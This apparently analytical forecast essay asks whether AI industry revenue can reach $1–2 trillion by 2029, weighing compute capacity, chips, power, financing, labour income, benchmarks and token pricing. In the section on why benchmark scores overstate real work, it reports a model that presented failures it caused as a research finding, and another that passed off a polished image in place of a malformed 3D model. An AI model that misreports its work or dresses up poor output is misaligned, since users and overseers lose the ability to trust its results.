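Simple extrapolation has done better than predictions of an early slowdown. At the start of 2025, the two companies' combined run rate was $6.5 billion, 3.1 times what it had been a year earlier. Extending that growth rate would have given $20 billion a year later, and assuming that growth would slow to twofold would have given $13 billion. The actual figure was $30 billion. At the start of 2026, extrapolation gave about $140 billion for the end of the year. The companies had reached $131 billion by the end of October, so that forecast will probably be close unless November's standstill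 at OpenAI spreads. In November, Omdia, which had expected a more ordinary slowdown, made its largest upward revision since the pandemic.

However, that record covers only two years, and the industry was selling less than $10 billion a year at the start of that period. Extrapolation works until growth slows, and it can't predict when that will happen. To reach $2 trillion, AI companies would have to keep growing by 74% a year at sizes where, as You and Bye observe, mature technology companies have grown by 20 to 30% a year.

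## Checking whether enough computing capacity can be built and paid for

AI companies sell the use of computers, so a forecast of their revenue implies a forecast of how many data centers will be running. Sales can grow by 74% a year to $2 trillion only if builders, chipmakers and investors provide enough buildings, chips and money. A data center's capacity is usually measured by the electric power it can draw, in gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, one gigawatt would supply around a million American homes.

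### From revenue to gigawatts

Amodei described a simplified AI company in his interview with Patel. It spends $100 billion a year on computing, half for training new models and half for inference, which means running finished models for customers. The inference supports $150 billion of revenue, leaving $50 billion after the whole computing bill. The company's gross margin on inference, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is two thirds.

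The yearly computing bill is *T* × (1 − *m*) ÷ *s*, where *T* is yearly revenue, *m* is gross margin and *s* is the share of computing used for inference. If the margin is two-thirds and half of computing is used for inference, the bill for $2 trillion of revenue is $2 trillion × ⅓ ÷ ½, or about $1.3 trillion. Amodei put the price of each gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion a year. In a later interview, *Dylan Patel — Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, used $10 billion to $13 billion. At Amodei's prices, $2 trillion of revenue needs about 90 to 130 gigawatts, and $1 trillion needs half as much.

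Many calculations use a much lower gross margin of 30 to 40%, based on The Information's February 2026 article *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts*. OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, against a forecast of 46%. Anthropic expected 40% for 2025, ten percentage points below its earlier goal. If margins are 30 to 40% and half of computing spending still goes to inference, $2 trillion of revenue requires $2.4 trillion to $2.8 trillion of computing, or 160 to 280 gigawatts. AI companies would then spend more on computing than they earned, and investors would have to cover at least $400 billion a year. An industry of that size could not sustain such losses for long, so either margins would have to rise or companies would have to train less.

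Anthropic's accounts have since shown a much higher margin than in Amodei's example. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that the company spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. That left 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. But serving customers used at most 27% of Anthropic's computing, compared with half in the example, and most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. These two differences partly cancel out. Anthropic's computing cost 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), compared with 67% in the example. At 55%, $2 trillion of revenue would require $1.1 trillion of computing, or 73 to 110 gigawatts.

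That result is probably too favourable. Anthropic had ordered its capacity 12 to 18 months earlier, so its computing bill stayed fixed while sales surged, and it told investors that customers wanted more than it could supply. Revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter, based on the $17 billion of revenue and $10 billion of computing costs in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). The bill may also leave out computers that cloud companies use to run Claude for their own customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these would add about a quarter to Anthropic's total. That would raise the $1.1 trillion to almost $1.4 trillion, close to the result from Amodei's figures.

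Profit margins can cover different costs, so comparing them requires checking what each one includes. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* reports that OpenAI's "compute margin" was about 70% in October 2025. Its gross margin that year was 33%. The compute margin counts only the cost of serving paying users, and more than 90% of ChatGPT users don't pay. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026) put the company's gross margin at about 44%. That is roughly half the 85% in the filing, but almost exactly the share of revenue Anthropic had left after paying for all its computing, including training.

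Dividing a company's revenue by its gigawatts of computing capacity avoids the question of margins. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, lists capacity of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and annualised revenue of $2 billion, $6 billion and just over $20 billion. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt in each of the three years. Dylan Patel expected Anthropic and OpenAI to have five to six gigawatts each in late 2026, which would put their combined revenue of $131 billion at $11 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt.

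| Basis | Yearly revenue per gigawatt | Gigawatts for $1 trillion | Gigawatts for $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's simplified figures | $15–22.5 billion | 44–67 | 89–133 |
| Same, with a 30–40% margin | $7–12.5 billion | 80–140 | 160–280 |
| Anthropic's accounts, first half of 2026 | $18–27 billion | 37–55 | 73–110 |
| OpenAI's reported capacity, 2023–2025 | $10 billion | 100 | 200 |
| Both companies, late 2026 | $11–13 billion | 76–92 | 153–183 |

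Friar was trying to persuade investors that more computing brings more revenue. A steady ratio of revenue to gigawatts doesn't prove this, because OpenAI may have bought capacity in proportion to its sales. The ratio is still informative because it stayed steady over two years in which chips improved. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold, from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.7 million, while its revenue grew tenfold. Revenue per unit of computing power therefore fell by about 40%, but revenue per gigawatt stayed the same. Better chips have mostly given customers more computing for the same money, so a forecaster should convert revenue into gigawatts, not chips.

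### Whether capacity can triple every year

Amodei estimated that the industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and triple that amount each year, reaching about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. On that path, the industry would have enough capacity for $2 trillion of revenue by the end of 2028 on most of the bases in the table, provided that most of that capacity went to selling AI.

The world's stock of computing power has roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025 and that new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. Stanford's AI Index, as reported by Business Today (2026), puts the stock's yearly growth at 3.3 times. Electric power has grown more slowly because each generation of chips does more work per watt. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts that improvement at about 40% a year, which implies that newly installed power grows about 1.9 times a year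 (2.7 ÷ 1.4).

Measurements of individual sites show the same gap. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing power at one site has grown 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, while the record for electric power has grown 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months. OpenAI's power did triple in both 2024 and 2025, but it was taking a growing share of the world's capacity, which the whole industry can't do.

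| Gigawatts added in | Amodei's path | From 10, growing 1.9 times a year | From 15, growing 2.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 | 10 | 15 |
| 2027 | 30–40 | 19 | 35 |
| 2028 | 100 | 36 | 79 |
| 2029 | 300 | 69 | 183 |
| Total | 440–455 | 134 | about 310 |

The slower paths may start too low, since Dylan Patel expected about 20 gigawatts in the United States alone in 2026. Estimates of this kind also mix a site's total power with the smaller amount that reaches its computers. A forecaster who adds up one and divides by the other will be wrong by a wide margin, even before making any assumption about growth.

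### Chips, electricity and local opposition

Chipmakers probably won't be able to supply Amodei's 300 gigawatts in 2029. According to Kandek (2026), in notes on the Dylan Patel interview, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin generation takes about 55,000 wafers of the most advanced logic chips, 6,000 of an older kind and 170,000 of memory. Printing them occupies about 3.5 extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. About 300 are in use worldwide, and ASML ships about 70 a year, perhaps rising to just over 100 by 2030. That would allow about 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year by 2030 at the high end, so 300 gigawatts in 2029 is out of reach unless chips need much less printing per gigawatt. Phones and computers also need these machines, and Kandek notes that chipmakers are already making fewer phone chips to make room for AI.

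The faster path's 183 gigawatts would take nearly all the machines likely to exist by then, while the slower path's 69 gigawatts would need about 240, fewer than are running today. But a shortage can come well before that limit. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* names the most advanced wafer lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, as one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest, after earlier shortages of chip packaging and data center power.

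Dylan Patel thinks electricity is a smaller obstacle, at least in the United States. The large cloud companies prepare for it years in advance, and he said a big part of Google's 2026 spending was deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029. According to Epoch AI, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a data center begun at the start of 2028 could be earning money before 2030.

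Opposition from voters may be harder to plan for. Understanding AI reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, after many candidates campaigned against data centers, and that they are expected to put AI regulation near the top of their agenda in January. Epoch AI estimates that more than 70% of the world's AI computing is in the United States, so American rules on sites and power connections could slow the whole industry. No such law exists yet. A restriction would have to pass before 2029 to affect the forecast, and one passed in 2027 would arrive just as companies choose sites for 2029.

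### How much capacity the AI companies can take over

Frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models, probably used just under half of the AI computing operating at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20%, with xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta making up the rest of the labs' share. It converted OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips and put Anthropic above 1 million, partly on the basis of an internal OpenAI memo. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. Much of the computing outside the frontier labs is used to choose advertisements and posts for social media feeds, run smaller companies' models, or generate images and video. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data.

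The two companies can therefore grow faster than the world's supply of computing capacity for a while by outbidding other users, as they have already begun to do. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center that its competitor xAI had built for itself, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026.

Epoch AI worked out how long this could last. If the two companies start with 20% of the world's computing capacity and quadruple theirs every year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching 80% within five. They would have about 60% at the end of 2029, so they would still have room to grow at the deadline. But if the five largest developers all grew that fast from a combined share of just under half, they would be using all of the world's capacity some time in 2028.

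After that, the labs could grow only as fast as the world builds new computing capacity. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling every year would then require spending on chips and data centers to more than double annually, even as computing gets cheaper. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $4 trillion in 2029, more than 3% of world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has by then begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Even without that speedup, it doesn't expect progress to stop, because flat spending would still add chips for years.

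If revenue per gigawatt stays about where it is, raising revenue from $345 billion to the $2 trillion threshold requires the power behind AI sales to grow by 74% a year. If efficiency also improves by 40% a year, computing capacity would grow about 2.4 times each year, which is slower than the recent tripling and well below quadrupling.

Business Today's figures imply about 30 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide in early 2026. Growth on the slower path would bring the total to about 165 gigawatts at the end of 2029, and growth on the faster path would bring it to about 340. If companies that sell AI use half of that capacity and earn $10 billion to $15 billion from each gigawatt, their revenue could reach $0.8 trillion to $1.2 trillion on the slower path and $1.7 trillion to $2.6 trillion on the faster one. The slower path could support $2 trillion only if those companies used at least 80%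 of the world's capacity or earned much more from each gigawatt, which Anthropic's accounts suggest is possible.

### Ordering before demand is known

Amodei explained why a company that believes his forecast still can't order enough computing to meet it. Reserving or building data centers takes a year or two, and the contracts run for several years. If Anthropic's run rate, about $10 billion at the start of 2026, kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To serve that demand, Amodei said, Anthropic might have to commit to $1 trillion of computing a year for five years, or $5 trillion. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the yearly bill.

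In his simplified figures, each dollar of inference capacity that nobody uses costs the company a dollar, and each dollar of capacity it lacks costs two dollars in lost profit. A company that could survive any loss would maximize its average profit by ordering enough to meet demand two times in three, which is more than its middle forecast. It could also train models on the unused capacity. Companies order less than the forecast because one very bad year could ruin them, leaving no later good years to make up for the loss.

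Dwarkesh Patel argued that Anthropic's orders for computing were inconsistent with Amodei's predictions, because someone who expects a "country of geniuses" within three years should want $10 trillion of computing by 2029. Amodei replied that so much computing doesn't exist, and that a company that bought it would go bankrupt if the technology arrived even a year late, in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027. This answers the objection, but it also means that Anthropic's orders are weak evidence about when Amodei expects the technology to arrive.

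Anthropic ordered too little computing capacity for 2026. Its revenue run rate grew about ninefold in ten months, close to the tenfold growth that Amodei had decided not to plan for. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying customers running into usage limits and outages in the spring. Dylan Patel said Anthropic had to turn to lower-quality suppliers and pay more, either through higher rents or by giving cloud companies a share of its sales. He had seen AI labs pay as much as $2.40 an hour for H100 chips that cost about $1.40 an hour to run. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which it named as a main cause of its $567 million operating loss. OpenAI also misjudged demand, signing far larger contracts in 2025 before its revenue stopped growing in the autumn of 2026.

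Anthropic's computing commitments give a rough idea of how much revenue it is prepared for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts them at $900.9 billion, up from $807 billion in the first public version of its filing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The difference, $381 billion over 39 months, is about $117 billion a year. At $1.70 to $2.08 of revenue per dollar of computing, that would support annual sales of $200 billion to $245 billion. Anthropic reportedly aims for close to $200 billion. Goldman Sachs' forecast of $636 billion or more for 2030 would need about three times as much computing as the contracts provide.

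Anthropic can still commit to buying more computing capacity. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from $55 billion to $266 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of the capacity running in December 2029 will have to be ordered between late 2027 and late 2028, so the companies will decide how much to buy after seeing 2027 sales.

### Paying for it

The cloud companies that build most of the data centers are spending at a rate with few precedents. According to Understanding AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier and almost as much as in all of 2024. Analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027, and they have repeatedly raised their forecasts. The consensus for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

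In 2025 these companies could pay for the boom from the cash their businesses generate, but now only Microsoft can. Capital expenditure exceeds operating cash flow at Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle, and this is a first for Google in its 22 years as a public company. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports Epoch AI's finding that spending is growing about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. To fill the gap, AI companies including Google, Meta and Oracle have sold or priced more than $300 billion of shares in 2026. Others have issued bonds, and FactSet (2026) also lists large leases as a source of funding.

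On the slower building path, the industry might need around half a trillion dollars from outside investors in 2028 and $1.7 trillion in 2029. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has estimated that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion to build. A McKinsey projection in The Information of 156 gigawatts for about $7 trillion works out at $45 billion per gigawatt. At Huang's price, the slower path costs about $950 billion in 2027, $1.8 trillion in 2028 and $3.4 trillion in 2029. The estimate of outside funding assumes that the five companies' cash flow roughly matched their spending in the third quarter of 2026 and keeps growing by 23% a year, reaching about $1.3 trillion in 2028 and $1.7 trillion in 2029. The faster path would cost about $1.7 trillion in 2027, well above what analysts expect the five companies to spend, though other firms build data centers too.

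Cash flow would rise faster than 23% if AI sales reached the threshold, because the labs would then be paying the cloud companies more than $1 trillion a year in rent. The industry would need the most outside money if sales disappointed, just when investors would be least willing to provide it. If spending stayed at $1 trillion a year from 2027, it would buy about 20 gigawatts a year and leave the world with a little over 100 gigawatts at the end of 2029. If AI sellers used half of that capacity and earned $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, their revenue could reach only $500 billion to $800 billion. Reaching either threshold therefore depends on spending continuing to rise, labs taking over other users' computers, or each gigawatt earning more.

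People who follow the industry disagree about whether money is already the limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips, says capital rather than computing has become the main bottleneck. Those companies borrow heavily to buy chips and know the difficulty at first hand, but they also gain from easier credit. Anthropic's finances support Epoch AI's conclusion for the next year or so. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, nearly all it had ever raised. That is almost twice the coming year's $70.7 billion.

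The later payments depend on revenue growth. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover the commitments. Exponential View agrees on the amount but differs on how likely it is. It considers the target easy to reach because it estimates that sales need to grow only about 2% a month through 2030. That growth would raise the run rate from $81 billion to about $220 billion by the end of 2030.

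### If investors lose confidence

OpenAI's experience in the second half of 2025 is a small example of how doubts about funding can delay computing deals. The company had signed contracts worth far more than it could then pay, and investors began to doubt that it ever would. Shares in two of its suppliers, Oracle and CoreWeave, fell sharply. Dylan Patel said suppliers refused to sign new deals with OpenAI for about four months. They resumed signing after it raised $110 billion. More recently, OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion but got $11 billion.

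A longer loss of confidence would affect revenue only after a delay. Builders would finish most sites already under construction, and the labs would go on using them. Anthropic would still owe its fixed payments, though Muppidi and Hirsch note that it could leave its deal with SpaceX on 90 days' notice from 2027. SpaceX would then need another tenant for data centers that cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Labs short of money could also move computers from training to serving customers. Anthropic uses barely a quarter of its computing for customers, so it could double what it sells without any new sites, but it would risk falling behind with its next model.

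The date of a loss of confidence therefore matters more than its size. A loss of confidence in late 2027 would interrupt the orders meant for 2029, while one in 2029 would hardly change how much capacity was running that December. If revenue were growing 74% a year and on course to reach $2 trillion by the deadline, a one-year setback would mean revenue of about $1.15 trillion at the deadline. That is still above the lower threshold, but revenue would pass the higher one a year late.

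## Estimating how much paid work AI could do and what sellers could charge

Data centers can earn trillions of dollars a year only if customers have that much work for AI and will pay enough for it. Customers already pay people to work, so one way to estimate AI's possible revenue starts from the world's payroll and multiplies four numbers:

revenue = *W* × *a* × *p* × *c*

*W* is the labour income paid for some kind of work, *a* is the share of that work AI does, *p* is AI's price as a fraction of what the worker costs, and *c* is the share of the resulting spending that the sellers in question collect.

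### Amodei's $3 trillion

Amodei used this method in a footnote to a January 2026 essay. He assumed that world labour income was $60 trillion a year and that a company supplied labour at 20% of the human cost and had a 25% market share. The result is $60 trillion × 20% × 25%, or $3 trillion a year.

The footnote gives no value for *a*. If the 25% is the company's share of AI spending, *a* has to be 100%, which means AI does all paid work, including nursing and bricklaying. If the 25% is a share of all labour, AI has to do only a quarter of the world's paid work, and its sellers collect everything customers spend on AI. The second reading suits the revenue threshold better, because the threshold covers the whole industry and so sets *c* to 100%. The essay's $3 trillion combines the revenue of AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps application makers, so it counts some dollars twice.

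Most of the $60 trillion pays for work that AI can't yet attempt, so it helps to run the formula on narrower kinds of work. For computer-based work, a starting point is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of 44 mainly digital American occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year. The United States produces about 27% of world output, so if these occupations earned the same share of output everywhere, they would earn about $11 trillion worldwide. This estimate is rough because poorer countries have fewer desk jobs, the 44 occupations leave out many others, and the researchers counted an occupation as digital if as few as 60% of its tasks were. For software, if 30 million professional developers each cost their employers $50,000 a year, the total payroll is $1.5 trillion.

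| Kind of work | Labour income | Revenue if AI does all of it at 20% of the cost | Share AI must do for $1 trillion | Share AI must do for $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All paid work | $60 trillion | $12 trillion | 8% | 17% |
| Knowledge work, by Anthropic's figure | $40 trillion | $8 trillion | 13% | 25% |
| Computer-based work, scaled up from GDPval | $11 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 45% | 91% |
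| Software | $1.5 trillion | $0.3 trillion | out of reach | out of reach |

Software alone can't reach either threshold at this price, even if developers cost twice as much as assumed. Computer-based work can reach $2 trillion only if AI does nearly all of it. Anthropic's $40 trillion figure measures the value knowledge workers create, which is more than they are paid, so it makes the thresholds look far easier to reach.

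The table assumes a fixed amount of work, but Amodei thinks demand for labour would almost certainly grow as labour got cheaper. In the same essay, as Fortune (2026) reported, he distinguishes companies that use AI to do the same work with fewer people from those that use it to do more with the same number. The payroll limits spending on AI only for the first kind.

### Tests built on paid work

The *a* in the formula depends on which work AI can finish to a standard that customers accept. The closest thing to a direct test is the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, which uses 240 projects that clients had already bought from freelancers, including 3D models, animations, floor plans and web apps. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what the freelancer delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as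 good. The best AI agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Newer models would probably do better.

Clients paid $600 on average for these projects, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI. The testers let Fable 5 use up to $150 of computing per project, or 25% of the freelancer's price, and let the other models use up to $50. A buyer would also pay for failed attempts, so if every attempt used its full allowance, an acceptable project would cost about $950 from Fable 5 and $600 from Opus 4.8, not counting the time spent sorting good work from bad. Many attempts cost less than the cap, and a sensible buyer would send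 AI only the projects it tends to do well. Still, Amodei's 20% isn't yet a realistic price for this work as a whole.

GDPval tests AI on 1,320 tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote or an insurance report. Other experts compared the AI and human results without being told which was which. In the original study, the best model matched or beat the human on 47.6% of tasks. The figure has since risen to 84.9% for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI, which designed the test and sells the model.

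GPT-5.5 matches professionals on 85% of GDPval tasks but 6% of Remote Labor Index projects. The Remote Labor Index projects took freelancers 29 hours on average, compared with seven hours for a GDPval task, but the Center for AI Safety found that success does not fall as projects get longer. The kind of work matters more than its length. Most of the freelance projects call for images, sound or 3D models, which AI handles less well than documents and spreadsheets. Neither collection is a fair sample of the economy, so neither percentage can simply be used as *a* in the formula.

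Harder tests leave models more room to improve. GDPx, from SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and quantitative trading. Its designers chose these fields because they expect the best models to be most valuable there. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Safety filters that block some biology and cybersecurity requests lower both scores. The pace of improvement is more informative than the current scores. On AutomationBench, another test of professional work, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, up from its predecessor's 18.1%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

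### Why a high score need not mean a finished job

A GDPval task comes with everything needed to do it, and the AI delivers its answer in one go. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or talking to co-workers, and the models they tested did worse when given less context. Employees usually have to find out what the task is first. Brand and Burnham conclude that even AI with near-perfect scores would shift people towards delegating and checking work rather than automate whole jobs.

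Small failure rates also compound when tasks depend on one another. If AI gets each step of a ten-step job right 85% of the time and nobody checks between steps, it gets the whole job right only about 20% of the time.

When a person has to check AI's work, the value of AI depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a person needs *h* hours to do a task, AI succeeds with probability *s*, and checking the result takes *v* hours. If the person redoes every failure from scratch, the average time is *v* + (1 − *s*) × *h*. For a seven-hour task with an 85% success rate and one hour of checking, roughly the time GDPval's graders spent on each comparison, the average is about two hours. AI saves five hours, and a customer might pay a good part of what those hours are worth. For a 29-hour freelance project with a 15.8% success rate and two hours of checking, the average is 26.4 hours, so AI saves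 less than a tenth of the time.

Using another AI to check the work doesn't yet solve this problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models. When it graded newer ones, it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive architectural picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was a crude, malformed block. A judge that didn't open the 3D file would have missed the difference.

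In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that when Epoch AI tested Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on its own staff's work, they met 65% of the criteria it applies to employees, but every piece of work would have needed revision or rejection. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget, so 22% of runs produced no answer, and it then presented those failures as a discovery about the models. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard.

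However, Hong and colleagues had dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that task. If other work follows the same pattern, sales could rise suddenly when a model becomes good enough to use without much correction, even if test scores have been rising smoothly.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 close to expert level at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. But he points out that this leaves out dealing with people and the physical world, and that most jobs involve many tasks besides using a computer. Those other tasks can limit how much AI speeds up the whole job.

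### Where the revenue has come from

Chat was the first AI product to bring in large sums. Mint reports that almost 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay $8 a month or more. If all 1.2 billion paid $8 a month, subscriptions would bring in about $115 billion a year, far short of the thresholds.

Coding agents came next and now bring in more revenue. They have spread quickly partly because programmers can easily check code by running it. But an Anthropic investor told Mint that revenue from agents follows an "extreme power law", with a few customers buying most of it and software engineers nearly always the heaviest users. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports similar concentration in data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. The top 1% of firms on its platform account for about 80% of what businesses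 there pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Those firms spend about $7,200 per employee per month.

That is $86,400 a year per employee, more than a typical developer costs under the $50,000 assumption. So these firms can't just be buying cheaper labour for work they already did. They may be doing far more work than before, or wasting money on experiments. If the spending is worthwhile, the same amount for each of 23 million employees would bring AI sellers $2 trillion a year. But very few firms spend so much. AI spending is negligible in the accounts of even the biggest corporate buyers, according to the Exponential View report that DeLong quotes.

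The next large source of revenue would have to be other office work, such as finance, law, accounting and customer service. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched agents in 2026 for people who don't write code, and set up consulting businesses to help customers use them. A person familiar with Ode, Anthropic's consulting business, told Mint that more than half of the clients whose processes it helped redesign had raised their profits by at least $10 million. This is encouraging, but the source is close to the seller and the clients paid for special help. Manual work, a large part of the $60 trillion, would first require capable robots.

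Payroll doesn't limit what AI companies can earn from advertising. OpenAI's advertising run rate is $3 billion a year, three times its August level, but that is only $2.50 for each weekly user. Even at $50 per user, its advertising revenue would be $60 billion a year.

### What happens when prices fall

AI companies charge business customers mainly by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Kostov's *The State of the AI Economy* summarises research by Exponential View, which found that each 10% cut in token prices raises use by 12 to 18%. Each such cut would therefore raise total spending on tokens by about 1% (0.9 × 1.12) to 6% (0.9 × 1.18).

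Halving the price takes about 6.6 successive cuts of 10%, because 0.9^6.6 is about 0.5. If every cut raises use by the same percentage, use grows to 1.12^6.6, or 2.1 times its original level, at the low end (12% per cut) and 1.18^6.6, or 3.0 times, at the high end (18% per cut). At half the price, spending is then about 1.05 to 1.5 times its original level.

| Rise in use after a 10% price cut | Use after prices halve | Spending after prices halve | Halvings needed to go from $345 billion to $2 trillion |
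|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2.1 times | up 5% | more than 30 |
| 18% | 3.0 times | up 49% | 4.4 |

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that prices for the cheapest class of models halve about every 1.1 years. At that pace they would halve almost three times by the end of 2029. Falling prices alone would then raise the industry's revenue from $345 billion to between $400 billion and $1.1 trillion. Any further growth would have to come from better models and new uses, which increase demand at any given price.

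Recent growth in token use does seem to have come from both lower prices and other causes. Fortune (2026) reported that the consulting firm Bain found token costs halved over 2025 while use grew by 450%, or 5.5-fold. By Exponential View's range, halving the price would multiply use by 2.1 to 3.0. Other causes would then have multiplied it by another 1.9 to 2.6. Bain's analysts point to agents, which use more tokens per request, and to companies upgrading to newer models. A forecaster who credited the whole 5.5-fold rise to lower prices would greatly overestimate how much the next price cut will increase use.

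*State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, estimates a much smaller response to price, with use only 0.5 to 0.7% higher when the price is 10% lower. At that rate, halving prices would cut spending almost in half. But the study compares different models at different prices, and the expensive ones are often better, so it can't show how use would change if a given model's price fell. Exponential View's range fits the industry's history better.

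The relation should weaken as AI gets cheaper, because tokens are only part of the cost of using it. A customer also pays people to set up the work and check it. Suppose tokens make up half of the total cost of an AI-assisted task, and each 1% cut in the total cost raises use by 3%. A 1% cut in token prices then raises use by 1.5%, and spending on tokens grows. Once tokens have fallen to a fifth of the total, the same cut raises use by only 0.6%, and spending shrinks. Further price cuts can raise revenue only if checking gets cheaper too. The relation would also fail in any field where AI did most of the work it could do, unless customers there found new work for it.

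Sellers also care about profit, which can fall while revenue rises. A company with $100 of sales and a gross margin of 85%, like Anthropic's in the first half of 2026, spends $15 on serving customers. If it halves its prices and its cost per token stays the same, sales at the low end of the range rise to $105, but serving costs rise to $32, so gross profit falls from $85 to about $74. At the high end, gross profit rises to $104. The company would also need two to three times as much computing to serve customers, which it may not have.

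### Competition and who keeps the value

Businesses on Ramp paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September, 41% less. The average fell partly because of price cuts, including an 80% cut to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and partly because customers moved to cheaper models. The most advanced models' share of use fell from about 53% to 45% in roughly a month. Spending per employee at the top 1% of firms fell by almost 10% in August, the opposite of what Exponential View's range predicts. One month of data from one group of firms is weak evidence, but these customers bring in most of the revenue.

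The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) likewise attributes a fall in a separate index of token spending to users choosing cheaper models. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan and colleagues write that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. If a mid-priced model is good enough for most office work, a better model will add revenue only from the harder tasks.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, threaten other sellers mainly by limiting what they can charge. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp use open-source or Chinese models, but OpenAI has cut Luna's price below that of some Chinese open-weight models. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist quoted by Nolan, expects Anthropic's market share to come under pressure as companies build specialised models on cheap open-source ones. Du also finds more competition. The standard index of market concentration,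 which adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is like going from about two equal-sized sellers to about five.

The best models have kept their price so far. Du finds no clear downward trend in the prices of flagship models, and models that reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't. Anthropic's customers on Ramp still pay about 90 cents per million tokens, nearly twice OpenAI's 48 cents. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, told Roytburg that Anthropic probably has some pricing power but that its advantage is shrinking.

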